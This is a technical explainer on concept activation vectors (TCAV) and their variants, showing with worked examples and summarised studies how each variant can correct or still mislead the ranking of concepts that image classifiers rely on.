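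A linear classifier that used only the first activation would confuse jerseys with bright pictures. Subtracting the second activation fixes this, because (z + n) − n = z, so the weights (1, −1) recover the concept perfectly. As a direction, however, (1, −1) means raising the first activation and lowering the second. Adding a jersey raises only the first, so the vector is 45 degrees off.

If the gradient of the class's logit is (1, 2), adding a jersey raises the logit at a rate of 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1. The sensitivity along the linear classifier's weight vector is 1 × 1 − 2 × 1 = −1, or about −0.7 after scaling the vector to length 1. If the gradient is the same in every picture, the jersey gets a TCAV score of 0 when it should get 1. This puts it at the bottom of the ranking even though it raises the logit and the linear classifier made no mistakes.

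Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, analyse this problem, which researchers had already noticed in brain imaging. They consider a concept that moves the activations along (1, 0), noise of variance 1 along the direction (sin τ, cos τ), and further noise of variance σ² in each activation. Training then tends to favour the weights (1, w), with

w = −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)

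These weights give the least spread within each group of all the weights that keep the two groups the same distance apart. For τ = 45° and σ² = 0, w is −1, as in the example. For σ² = 0.5, w is −0.5, and the vector is 27 degrees off the concept's direction instead of 45. The error disappears only if the shared noise runs exactly along that direction or at right angles to it.

The scale of the activations can also change the vector's direction. Suppose a concept raises two activations by 1 each, and a logistic regression gives both a weight of 1. If the first activation were ten times as large in every picture, the concept would move the activations by (10, 1), and the regression would compensate by changing its weights to (0.1, 1). The weights would then point almost 80 degrees away from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Rescaling the activations beforehand reduces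 the problem, but Pahde and colleagues note that analysts commonly skip this step.

### Subtracting the averages

The alternative that Pahde and colleagues propose, the pattern-CAV, turns the prediction around. A linear classifier predicts the concept label from the activations, whereas a pattern-CAV predicts the activations from the label. With a_i for the activations of picture i and t_i for its label (1 with the concept, 0 without), the two problems are:

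classifier-CAV: choose w and b to minimise Σ (t_i − w · a_i − b)² + λ‖w‖²

pattern-CAV: choose v and c to minimise Σ ‖a_i − t_i v − c‖²

The first line is for ridge regression, one of several linear classifiers that analysts use, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. In the second line, each activation gets its own fit, so no activation can serve to cancel the noise in another. For pictures without the concept, the best prediction c is their average. For pictures with it, the best prediction c + v is theirs. This gives

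v = average activations with the concept − average activations without it

In the example, let z be 1 in pictures with a jersey and 0 in the others. If n has the same average in both groups, it drops out of the subtraction and the pattern-CAV is (1, 0), which gives the correct sensitivity of 1. With a limited number of pictures, the noise doesn't cancel completely. For 50 pictures in each group and a standard deviation of 1 for n, the two averages of n typically differ by about 0.2, and this error shrinks with more pictures.

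More pictures don't help if n is higher in one set of pictures for a reason other than chance. Suppose n is 1 in pictures with a ball and 0 in pictures without one, and 75% of the jersey pictures but 25% of the others show a ball. The average of n is then 0.5 higher in the jersey pictures, and the pattern-CAV is (1.5, 0.5).

This can produce the kind of spurious rank that the jersey result suggests. If the logit depends only on the ball, with a gradient of (0, 1), jerseys have no effect on it. The pattern-CAV still has a sensitivity of 0.5 in every picture, so it wrongly gives the jersey a perfect score. The classifier-CAV, (1, −1), is also wrong, because its sensitivity of −1 gives the jersey a score of 0, as if jerseys counted strongly against "basketball".

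Pattern-CAVs can therefore correct a rank that comes from noise, but they also include any context that is more common in the concept pictures than in the comparison pictures. This probably explains why they came last on all three measures of concept alignment when Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested them on ordinary photographs, where horses, for example, tend to stand in pastures.

An analyst who knows which context to worry about can hold it fixed when comparing pictures. In the example, subtracting the averages gives (1, 0) both among the pictures that show a ball and among those that don't. Schnoor and colleagues similarly compared photographs of birds with and without an attribute within each species, then averaged over the species so that a common species couldn't dominate the vector. This method works only for contexts that somebody has labelled.

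### Birds defined by one part

Pahde and colleagues first tested pattern-CAVs in a simulation with two activations. The class's gradient was (1, −1) and the concept's direction was (1, 1), so the true sensitivity was 0. As the direction of the noise changed, the sensitivity to the pattern-CAV stayed at 0, while the sensitivity to the classifier-CAV rose and fell. They conclude that classifier-CAVs can produce arbitrary TCAV scores.

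They then used real networks and pictures in which they controlled the concept, for instance by stamping a date and time onto photographs of skin lesions. They ran the same photograph through the network with and without the stamp, and took the difference between the two lists of activations as the concept's true direction. At all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image classifier, the pattern-CAVs were closer to this direction than the classifier-CAVs. The classifier-CAVs were better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it.

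This measure suits pattern-CAVs rather well. If somebody adds a stamp to randomly chosen photographs, the average difference within pairs equals, apart from chance, the difference between the averages of the stamped and unstamped photographs. The comparison shows that classifier weights can miss a direction that subtraction finds, but it is weaker evidence about concepts that appear in their usual surroundings.

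To find out whether the direction affects the TCAV score, Pahde and colleagues needed to know which features their network relied on. They adapted FunnyBirds, a program that draws cartoon birds from interchangeable parts. In an earlier version of the paper, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) describe ten classes, each with 500 training and 100 test pictures. A yellow beak of a particular shape defined each of four classes, and a wing of a particular shape and colour defined each of the other six. All the other parts varied at random, so a network could only recognise a class by its defining part.

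They computed the TCAV score for each class's defining part at the last convolutional layer and reported its distance from the neutral value:

ΔTCAV = |TCAV − 0.5|

The maximum score is 0.5. Averaged over the ten classes, pattern-CAVs reached it on VGG16 and the more recent EfficientNet-B0. The vectors from four kinds of linear classifier scored lower on both, although the networks had no other feature to use. On ResNet18, every kind of vector reached 0.5.

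Maps of the sensitivity at each position suggest a reason. On VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern-CAVs had positive sensitivity mostly on the defining part, while classifier-CAVs had noisy values across the picture. TCAV adds up the sensitivities at all positions, so the noise can outweigh the part. Suppose a wing covers 10 of 196 positions and each contributes 0.1, for a total of 1. If each of the other 186 positions contributes −0.01, the overall total is −0.86, and the wing appears to count against its own class. On ResNet18, the sensitivity was positive across the whole picture, so noise was unlikely to make the total negative.

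A ball is a small object too, so this kind of noise could push it below the jersey, and pattern-CAVs might restore its rank. But the FunnyBirds test covers only parts that matter. A method that gave every concept a score of 1, or every concept a score of 0, would also get the full 0.5, because ΔTCAV ignores the sign. The results show that pattern-CAVs are less likely to miss a concept the network relies on, but not that they give low scores to concepts the network doesn't use.

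### Neckties and blond hair

In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of vector on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained three networks to tell blond people from everyone else. About 99% of the blond people in the collection wear no necktie, so a network could learn to treat a necktie as a sign that somebody isn't blond.

Neckties scored 1.000 for "not blond" at all 15 layers tested with pattern-CAVs. With support vector machines instead, the scores ranged from 0.45 to 1 and failed the significance test at three layers. Aslam and colleagues conclude that pattern-CAVs capture the right direction.

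A contaminated vector would also produce these perfect scores. Most people who wear neckties in such photographs are probably men, so the average picture with a necktie also differs from the average picture without one in hair length and facial features. If few of the men in the collection are blond, a vector that partly represents "man" would also raise the logit for "not blond" in every picture. The experiment didn't test how the networks respond when a necktie is added or removed and the face stays the same.

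There is stronger evidence that pattern-CAVs give steadier scores. On concepts for skin lesions in a ResNet-50, the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.27 with support vector machines to 0.11 with pattern-CAVs, and it fell similarly for most other combinations of network and dataset. A support vector machine depends on the few pictures closest to its dividing surface, which can change with every random batch, whereas the average used by a pattern-CAV depends on all the pictures. Pattern-CAVs can therefore correct a rank that one unlucky batch produced, but they can also make a contaminated result look more reliable because it varies less between runs.

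### Outlines and shared weights

Segmentation-CAVs, which Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tested, deal with context more directly. An ordinary CAV has one label per picture, so everything in a picture of a horse counts as "horse". A segmentation-CAV learns from the object's outline, so positions inside the outline are positive examples of the concept and the pasture around the horse is a negative example.

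In the earlier example with a jersey and a ball, suppose the layer has 12 positions with two activations each. In a jersey picture, one position shows the jersey and has activations of (4, 0), another shows the ball and has (0, 3), and the other ten are empty. The activations sum to (4, 3), which led to a CAV of (0.8, 0.6) and a perfect score for a concept with no effect. If the jersey is outlined, the average is (4, 0) inside the outline and (0, 0.27) outside it. Subtracting the outside average from the inside average and scaling the result to length 1 gives a CAV of (0.998, −0.07).

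If the logit depends only on the ball, the improved vector changes the sensitivity at each position from 0.6 to −0.07. This is much closer to the correct value of 0, but because it is negative, the TCAV score falls from 1 to 0. That score is still misleading, because it depends only on the sign of each sensitivity and not its size. An analyst who looked at the average sensitivity would see that the jersey hardly matters.

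Segmentation-CAVs can correct the rank of a concept that scores high because of its surroundings. But they can't separate the cloth of a jersey from the number printed on it, because both are inside the outline. Each position in a late layer also draws on a large part of the picture, so the activations at the jersey's position may contain information about a ball nearby. This may partly explain why segmentation-CAVs did best when the backgrounds changed but were still far from perfect. They also require outlines, which take more work to collect than labels.

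A translation-invariant CAV uses the same weights at every position, like the pooled vectors in the comparison by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues. If g_p is the gradient at position p, the sensitivities are:

ordinary CAV: S(x) = Σ g_p · v_p

translation-invariant CAV: S(x) = Σ g_p · v = (Σ g_p) · v

An ordinary CAV can miss an object that its concept pictures always show in one place. Suppose the ball was always on the left in those pictures, so v_p is 1 on the left and 0 on the right, while the shared v is 1. In a match photograph with the ball on the right, the gradient might be 0 on the left and 2 on the right. The ordinary sensitivity is 0, and the translation-invariant one is 2. This variant can therefore correct the rank of an object that appears in one place in the concept pictures and another in the class's pictures. It also removes clues that depend on location, such as the upper corner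 of sky that helped identify buildings.

Sharing the weights leaves far fewer numbers to estimate (512 instead of 100,352 at layer 4c of GoogLeNet), so the vector has fewer ways to fit coincidences in 50 or 100 pictures. But it can no longer represent a concept whose position matters, such as stripes on the left. Sharing the weights also doesn't remove context that moves with the object. If a hand holds the ball in every concept picture, the vector can still include the hand.

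The same idea works for vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and keep a separate list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. An analyst can compute a token-level CAV from individual tokens instead of the whole layer and calculate the sensitivity for each patch. This CAV is translation-invariant, and if the analyst uses outlines to label the tokens, it is also a segmentation-CAV. But transformer layers pass information between all the tokens, so the token for a jersey may contain information about a ball on the other side of the picture. Many vision transformers also compute the logits from one extra token that belongs to no patch. In these models, the gradient for every other token is zero after the last layer, so a token-level score for the patches has to come from an earlier layer.

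### Merging the layers

Each vector described so far belongs to a single layer, but Nicolson and colleagues found that a concept can count towards a class at one layer and against it at the next. GCAV, a 2025 method, aligns a concept's vectors from different layers and merges them into one global vector, which can correct a rank that depends on the analyst's choice of layer.

Merging the vectors from different layers helps when their errors are unrelated, because the errors then partly cancel. But contaminated pictures cause the same error in every layer. If every jersey picture shows a ball, the jersey vector at each layer is likely to point partly towards balls, and so is the merged vector. Agreement between layers is also less informative when a method is designed to produce it. With separate vectors, a contradiction between two layers at least shows the analyst that something is wrong.

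### Looking further than a tiny step

The second family of variants keeps the concept vector but measures the effect of moving along it differently. TCAV's sensitivity is the effect of an infinitely small step along the vector, which can be a poor predictor of the effect of a whole object.

Suppose the "basketball" logit contains the terms 5 × min(b, 1) and 0.1 × j, where b is the ball activation and j is the jersey activation. The ball's contribution to the logit reaches its maximum of 5 when b is 1. In photographs with a clearly visible ball, b is 2, so a tiny increase in b doesn't change the logit. The sensitivity to the ball is therefore 0, and so is its TCAV score. The jersey has a sensitivity of 0.1 and a score of 1, so it ranks first, even though removing the ball would lower the logit by 5.

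Integrated gradients, a method that first served to make heat maps, can correct this. It averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the picture:

S(x) = v · ∫₀¹ ∇h(a₀ + t(a − a₀)) dt

Here a₀ stands for the activations of the baseline, for example a black picture, and a for those of the picture itself. Captum's tutorial combines TCAV with this method and approximates the integral with a few steps. In the example, b rises from 0 to 2 along the path. The gradient with respect to b is 5 over the first half and 0 over the second, so it averages 2.5. The ball now has a TCAV score of 1, like the jersey, and its sensitivity is 25 times the jersey's.

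Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), the method of Pfau and colleagues, takes a step of fixed size s along the vector and measures how far the output moves:

S(x) = h(f(x) + sv) − h(f(x))

They combined this sensitivity measure with their permutation test. A finite step can reveal effects that begin some distance from the current activation. Suppose the ball's term were 5 × max(0, b − 1), so that a ball had no effect until it was clearly visible. In a photograph with a half-hidden ball, b might be 0.5. The gradient is 0 everywhere between a baseline of b = 0 and that point, so neither TCAV nor integrated gradients would detect the ball. With a step of 1, b rises to 1.5 and the logit rises by 2.5.

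RCAV wouldn't help in the first example, though, because the effect has already leveled off by a ball activation of 2, so a further step changes nothing. Integrated gradients covers the path from the baseline to the picture, while RCAV goes beyond the picture. The ranking can therefore depend on the baseline chosen for integrated gradients and the step size chosen for RCAV. A very large step can produce activations that no photograph would cause, and the network's response to them may mean little.

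### Replacing the hard count

α-TCAV, the method of Schnoor and colleagues, replaces the count of positive sensitivities. It gives each of the class's m pictures a value between 0 and 1 and takes the average:

score = (1/m) Σ Φ(κ S(x_i) / τ_i)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. τ_i is the standard deviation of picture i's sensitivity, meaning how much it would typically change if the analyst drew new probe pictures. If κ is 1, a sensitivity of 0.1 counts as Φ(1), or 0.84, when its standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.54 when its standard deviation is 1.

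The number κ sets how sharp the curve is, and a very large κ gives the original hard count. Schnoor and colleagues single out two values. With κ = 1, each picture's value is the probability that its sensitivity is really positive, if the errors are normally distributed and the analyst has no prior reason to expect either sign. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the expected score equals the average that TCAV would get by splitting the probe pictures into s batches. In their calculations, the score's variance is about a third lower than that of the batch average.

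These values of κ can rank the same concepts differently. In the earlier table with five basketball pictures, the jersey scored 1 and the ball 0.8. Suppose the jersey vector's direction is uncertain by about 3.4 degrees. With κ = 1, the jersey's score drops to 0.83, still just ahead of the ball. With κ = 0.5, the value that corresponds to five batches, the jersey's score drops to 0.69 and the ball ranks first.

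Even then, the jersey ranks lower because its vector is uncertain, not because its effect is small. With ten times as many probe pictures, the standard deviations would fall to about a third, and the jersey would score 0.99 with κ = 1. So α-TCAV can correct the rank of a borderline concept that came first by luck, but not the rank of one whose effect is tiny and well measured.

Schnoor and colleagues tested the method with ten attributes and ten classes from a collection of bird photographs, and redrew the probe pictures 250 times for each setting. Smoothing made the scores vary less but hardly changed the order of the concepts, and the correlation between the rankings with and without it was close to 1. Replacing the plain difference between averages with the comparison within species had a larger effect, and often changed the share of pictures with a positive sensitivity considerably. They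 acknowledge that smoothing can't remove this kind of confounding from the vector.

### The last layer before the output

At a layer followed only by a weighted sum, a single CAV can only score 0 or 1, and the reason is easy to derive. For class k, with weights w_k and a constant b_k, the logit is

h_k(a) = w_k · a + b_k

Increasing one activation by a small amount raises the logit by that amount times its weight, so the gradient is w_k. The conceptual sensitivity is therefore

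S(x) = w_k · v

The picture x no longer appears on the right-hand side, so the TCAV score is 1 if w_k · v is positive and 0 otherwise.

Aslam and colleagues' method, E-TCAV, uses this result to save time. It computes w_k · v once instead of a gradient for every picture, and uses the answer as an estimate for the few preceding layers. This cut the running time by 13% to 32% in their tests. For the vector v, they recommend pattern-CAVs, which they call SignalCAV.

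The estimate is useful only if the earlier layers give similar scores. Aslam and colleagues measure this with an agreement score, which for a set of concepts C is

agreement = (1/|C|) Σ (1 − |TCAV at the earlier layer − TCAV at the last layer|)

With pattern-CAVs, agreement was mostly above 0.75 for the four layers before the last one. In RoBERTa, a language model that Aslam and colleagues trained to detect toxic comments, it was 1.000 at all five layers tested, compared with 0.44 to 0.70 for support vector machines. The main exception was ImageNet, which includes the basketball class. For stripes in several animal classes, agreement in a ResNet-50 fell from 1.000 in the next-to-last layer to 0.662 one layer earlier and 0.244 three layers before that. Support vector machines scored 0.950, 0.932 and 0.443 at the same layers. They did better at the two earlier layers, and Aslam and colleagues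 recommend them for such cases.

An agreement of 0.75 means that the scores differ by 0.25 on average, far more than the gaps between the top concepts in the repeated ACE experiment. E-TCAV may be accurate enough to show whether a concept counts for or against a class, but not whether jerseys rank above the ball.

Averaging over many runs again produces scores between 0 and 1, but a score is now the share of concept vectors that raise the logit, rather than the share of the class's pictures in which the concept matters. If 24 of 30 jersey vectors have a positive product with w_k, the average jersey score for basketball is 0.8.

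The product w_k · v is more informative than the score. At this layer, a step of any length along v changes the logit by that length times w_k · v. RCAV and integrated gradients would give the same ranking as the product. If the basketball weights are (0.1, 3), with a jersey vector of (1, 0) and a ball vector of (0, 1), both concepts have a TCAV score of 1, but their products are 0.1 and 3, which puts the ball first.

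An analyst can also subtract the weights of a rival class. The product (w_basketball − w_volleyball) · v shows whether a concept helps the classifier choose between the two sports. A jersey that raises both logits equally scores 0. The product will still be wrong if the jersey's vector v points partly towards the ball, because it will then include the ball's effect.

### Which spurious ranks can each variant correct?

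Some of these changes can be combined. An analyst who suspects that surroundings inflate the jersey's score could compute a translation-invariant segmentation-CAV and compare average sensitivities from integrated gradients instead of counting signs. If jerseys still rank above the ball, the vector or the score is less likely to be the cause, although errors that none of these variants address could remain. If the ball moves to the top, the earlier ranking described the classifier poorly, but the classifier itself hasn't improved. Changing what it relies on requires altering its weights, and Pahde and colleagues use concept vectors for that too.

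| Variant | What it changes | Spurious rank it can correct | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern-CAV | Subtracts average activations | A concept misjudged because classifier weights cancel noise | Context that is more common in the concept pictures |
| Segmentation-CAV | Learns from outlines | A concept that scores high because of its surroundings | Anything inside the outline |
| Translation-invariant CAV | Uses the same weights at every position | An object missed because the concept pictures show it elsewhere | Context that moves with the object |
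| GCAV | Merges vectors from several layers | A rank that depends on the choice of layer | Errors that all layers share |
| RCAV | Takes a finite step | A concept whose effect begins beyond a tiny step | Steps to unrealistic activations |
| TCAV with integrated gradients | Averages the gradient from a baseline | A concept whose effect has levelled off | The choice of baseline |
| α-TCAV | Replaces the hard count with a smooth curve | A borderline concept that came first by chance | Tiny effects with a precise vector |
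| E-TCAV | Uses the last layer before a linear output | None by its score; the product w · v can demote a tiny effect | Ties, and differences from earlier layers |

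## Does a high rank prove that the classifier relies on the concept?

A high rank is evidence, but not proof, that a classifier relies on a concept. The strength of that evidence depends on how often TCAV gives high scores to concepts that matter and unremarkable scores to concepts that don't. To test this, researchers have planted cues in training pictures, or drawn the pictures themselves, so that they can check what a network uses and compare that with TCAV's scores.

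### Captions under cabs and cucumbers

Kim and colleagues ran an early test of this kind with their captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each with a different amount of noise in the captions. With no noise, every picture of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. At a noise level of 30%, each picture had a 30% chance of getting a random word such as "rabbit" instead. A network could learn to use the caption, the object or both.

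They tested each network on pictures without captions, where its accuracy would be high if it could use the object and low if it had depended on the caption. They then computed TCAV scores for two concepts, "image" and "caption". The vector for "caption" came from captions on a background of randomly shuffled pixels, so the cabs and cucumbers in the pictures could not affect it.

The scores closely followed the networks' accuracy without captions. For cabs, that accuracy was high at every noise level, and the image concept always scored high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became noisier, and the score of the image concept rose with it. One of the cab networks had seen perfectly reliable captions and still used the cab more than the caption, which shows that a cue can predict the label in every training picture without becoming the one the network depends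 on.

The online workers who did little better than guessing had looked at saliency maps of two of these networks, made with two methods. Whenever one method led the workers to the right answer, the other didn't. No workers saw TCAV scores, so the experiment compares those scores with people's interpretations of saliency maps. It can't show whether people would have done better with TCAV.

The conditions also favoured TCAV, because there were only two concepts, the researchers knew both in advance, and the caption pictures were unusually clean. Accuracy without captions is only an approximate measure of reliance, since a network might use the caption when there is one and the object only when there isn't. The bird classifiers that Kirichenko and colleagues studied behaved rather like this. They recognised birds well on a plain background, but a misleading background could still cause errors.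 A stricter test would print "cucumber" under a picture of a cab and check which label the network predicts.

### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), also including Kim, ran a harder test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. They ask whether an explanation method could reveal this.

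They used X-rays of hands, which the networks sorted by bone age, X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. In each case, they added an artefact to the training pictures of a single class. It was either a small text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They then measured reliance directly:

spurious score = P(f(x with the artefact) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j)

Here f(x) is the label the network gives to picture x, and j is the class that had the artefact in training. For example, if a network labels 200 X-rays as something other than "pre-puberty" and adding the tag changes 180 of those labels to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three artefacts.

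They compared three families of explanation: heat maps, TCAV, and a method that ranks training pictures by their influence on a prediction. For each family, they asked three things:

- Does the explanation of a spurious network point to the artefact when the analyst tests for it?
- If the analyst doesn't know about the artefact, do the explanations of a spurious network look different from those of a normal one?
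- Does the explanation of a normal network wrongly point to the artefact?

Heat maps did fairly well on the first question. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of spurious networks for hand X-rays with a tag to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical and unrelated pictures score close to 0, the averages for four kinds of map ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. But a heat map can also highlight a tag that the network ignores. The maps of normal networks resembled the ideal map too, with averages of 0.46 to 0.61 for hands and 0.73 to 0.81 for dogs.

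TCAV gave fewer false alarms. When the tag or the stripes were among the concepts tested, its scores differed between spurious and normal networks. It detected the blur poorly even when the analyst tested for it. When the artefact was missing from the list, the two kinds of network showed no statistically significant difference in their scores on the remaining concepts. A statistical test on a short list of concepts can detect only large differences, so smaller ones may have existed. Still, those scores would have given an analyst little reason to be suspicious.

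The planted cues were also very strong. A network with a spurious score above 0.85 changes its answer almost every time the tag appears, whereas a basketball classifier may use both the jersey and the ball to some degree. The experiment shows that TCAV can detect a dominant visible cue, but not that it can rank two moderately important concepts correctly.

### Scores in the hands of users

To see what people would make of the explanations, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals and others didn't. They answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), with these median answers:

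| What participants saw | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both TCAV scores and a warning rejected the spurious network. Without a warning, TCAV users rated it 3, the middle of the scale, compared with 4 for the normal network. So TCAV did best of the three families, provided users already knew what kind of problem to look for.

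TCAV needs pictures of a concept before it can compute a score, so it can confirm a suspicion about a concept but can't reveal one that nobody thought to test. A high score for a hospital tag is a reason to investigate the tag. If the analyst tests only bones and joints, sensible scores for those don't show whether the network also relies on the tag. The analyst also has to pick the right class, since a tag that pushes the network towards "pre-puberty" may have little effect on the other age groups. Testing 100 concepts on all 1,000 ImageNet classes would mean checking 100,000 pairs.

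An analyst listing the obvious concepts for "basketball" might have tested the ball, the hoop and the floor, and never thought of jerseys. ACE found them because it takes its concepts from photographs of the class. But it doesn't check whether a concept is suspicious, so people have to notice when one is out of place.

### Searching for concepts that nobody has named

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responded within months to the finding by Adebayo and colleagues, and claims in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective" for unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a way to score how well any type of explanation detects such correlations, so researchers can compare heat maps with other methods on one scale. But even if the explanations of a network that relies on a spurious correlation differ measurably from those of a normal one, an analyst with only one network has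 nothing to compare it with.

Two newer methods start from the network and search for suspicious concepts. The first, from *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026), looks for them in the network's mistakes. Suppose a classifier fails to recognize a playground basketball game without jerseys and labels a volleyball match with jerseys as basketball. Strengthening the jersey concept would correct the first mistake, and weakening it would correct the second. If a concept follows this pattern across many mistakes, the network probably relies on it too much.

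The method needs a set of pictures with ordinary class labels, but no labels for backgrounds or other possible biases. It cuts the pictures that the network assigns to a class into patches and splits their activations into about ten concepts, using the same kind of factorization as CRAFT. For each misclassified picture, it then changes the activations a in the direction that reduces the error fastest:

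a′ = a − d∇L(a)

L is the loss for the correct label, and d sets the size of the step. The network's weights stay the same. Vitry and colleagues check which concepts switch on or off between a and a′, and compute a bias score for each concept:

bias score = ½ (share of missed pictures where it switches on + share of wrongly accepted pictures where it switches off)

Each share is net of switches in the opposite direction. If jerseys switched on in 70% of the missed basketball pictures and off in 60% of the wrongly accepted ones, their score would be 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat any score above 0.55 as a likely bias.

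Vitry and colleagues validated the method on data with known biases. For the waterbirds and landbirds, concepts that scored above 0.55 were mostly about the background: on average, more than 80% of the pixels in their most typical patches lay outside the bird. The concepts' activity also correlated with the type of background, at 0.39 on average, compared with 0.15 for other pairs of concept and bias. The researchers then suppressed the suspicious concepts while the network was running. Accuracy on the group the network handled worst rose from 45.9% to 63.8%, whereas suppressing the same number of random concepts lowered it to 43.7%. This third check is the most convincing because it changes the network's computation instead of comparing labels.

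The results were weaker for celebrity photographs, where the known bias in recognising blond hair was gender. The flagged concepts had a correlation of only 0.16 with gender, barely more than the other pairs. Their patches seemed to show the length and shape of hair. Suppressing them still raised accuracy for the worst group from 43.4% to 53.8%, so the method may have found something the network relied on that only partly overlapped with the official label. The random comparison averaged 45.4% but varied so much between runs that the difference is less certain than for the birds.

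False alarms are also possible. In networks trained on coloured digits without a colour bias, no concept scored above 0.7, but a score below that could still pass the threshold of 0.55. The method also assumes that the pictures a classifier misses usually contain the defining features of the class. This may not hold for basketball, because the classifier may miss a picture in which a hand hides the ball. The correcting step would then strengthen the ball concept, and the ball could look like a bias. Since the method learns from the network's mistakes, it works poorly when the network makes few of them on the available pictures.

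### Reading the connections of a vision transformer

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) trace how concepts connect across layers without relying on mistakes. They train a second model, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of a vision transformer's computation using a set of concepts, only a few of which are active at a time. The second model's weights show how strongly each concept feeds into concepts in later layers. Chen and colleagues call this network of connections a concept circuit.

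For a given class, one procedure finds the concept with the most influence on the logit, then examines the concepts that feed into it. A concept with a strong connection counts as spurious if it is rarely active in pictures of the class, and as causal if it is often active in them. In a transformer trained on ImageNet, this procedure flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", without anyone having suggested either.

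Chen and colleagues' evidence for these two discoveries is that *Spurious Features Everywhere* had already found the same two cues in other networks. That is encouraging, but it covers only two classes, and they didn't report painting over the graffiti to see whether the label changed.

Chen and colleagues did test the circuits more generally. For 50 ImageNet classes, they replaced the activity of the ten most strongly connected concepts with its average value. The accuracy of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, fell from 0.60 to 0.22, while doing the same to random concepts didn't reduce it. For the transformer trained on ImageNet labels, accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.44. So strong connections do tend to matter. But the test ranked connections by their weight multiplied by how often the two concepts were active together. Chen and colleagues added this second factor because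 concepts that are rarely active together can have large weights through interference alone. They also treat a strong connection to a rarely active concept as a sign that the concept is spurious, so interference could produce false discoveries of spurious concepts.

Their definition would probably not flag jerseys either. Jerseys are so common in basketball photographs that the method would classify them as causal if the network linked them strongly to basketball, although a jersey isn't what makes a picture show basketball. Chen and colleagues try to reduce this problem by combining pictures from three collections, but basketball players wear jerseys in most collections.

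A later experiment on waterbirds raised accuracy for the worst group from 0.48 to 0.71 by removing the concepts that pictures with water and land backgrounds didn't share. The researchers started with pictures already sorted by background, so the experiment didn't test whether those concepts could be found unaided. They also acknowledge that their circuits don't fully capture causal relations and that people still have to interpret the concepts.

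### Why a derivative is not an intervention

The TCAV score doesn't measure reliance, even when the analyst tests the right concept with a sound vector. The score comes from a derivative, which measures the effect of a tiny change to a picture's activations. Almost every basketball photograph already has a jersey, so the derivative mostly describes what would happen if the jersey signal in the activations became slightly stronger, not what would happen if it were gone.

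The difference can be large when one cue can stand in for another. Suppose the logit for "basketball" is 5 × max(j, b), where j is the jersey activation and b is the ball activation. In a typical photograph, j is 1.2 and b is 1, so the logit is 6. A tiny increase in j raises the logit at a rate of 5, and a tiny increase in b does nothing. If all the photographs are like this, jerseys get a TCAV score of 1 and the ball gets 0. At a rate of 5, one would expect removing the jersey to lower the logit by 5 × 1.2 = 6. It actually falls by only 1, because the ball takes over:

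| In the picture | Logit |
|---|---|
| Jersey and ball | 6 |
| Jersey only | 6 |
| Ball only | 5 |
| Neither | 0 |

The ranking suggests that the network relies on jerseys and not on balls, but either one is nearly enough on its own. Removing one concept at a time would also mislead, because neither removal changes the output much. To describe this network properly, an analyst has to test it with both concepts present, with only jerseys, with only balls, and with neither.

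A derivative can also measure the response to changes that never happen in real pictures. For example, two activations in a layer might always rise and fall by the same amount, and the logit might be 5a₁ − 4a₂. Adding a jersey raises both activations by 1, so the logit rises by 1. A CAV of (0.6, 0.8) is only about 8 degrees from the direction in which jerseys move the activations. Yet the sensitivity is 5 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.8 = −0.2 for every picture, so the TCAV score is 0. Moving along the CAV raises a₂ slightly more than a₁, which never happened in the training pictures, so training did not keep the network's response to such a change small.

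Real networks can react strongly to unnatural changes. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues present two images that their network labelled "zebra". One was near-random noise, and the other was a photograph of something other than a zebra, with changes too small to see. The researchers used the gradient to pick the most effective changes, so these cases are extreme, but they show how much the output can depend on directions that have no meaning for people.

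### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, propose to measure the effect of an intervention instead. For a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), they define

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the classifier's output for picture I, and E denotes the average. do(C = 1) means adding the concept to the picture and leaving everything else unchanged. This differs from choosing pictures that already contain the concept, because those may differ in other ways too.

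Goyal, Kim and colleagues show why this matters with a classifier that labels pictures of a single bar as horizontal (0) or vertical (1). In the training pictures, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore the colour. Recolouring a bar did not change the prediction, so the causal effect of colour was zero.

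Comparing the average output for green bars with that for red ones would give a very different answer. If the two classes are equally common, 90% of green bars and 10% of red bars are vertical. A perfect classifier then has an average output of 0.9 for green bars and 0.1 for red ones, a difference of 0.8, even though colour has no effect on its output.

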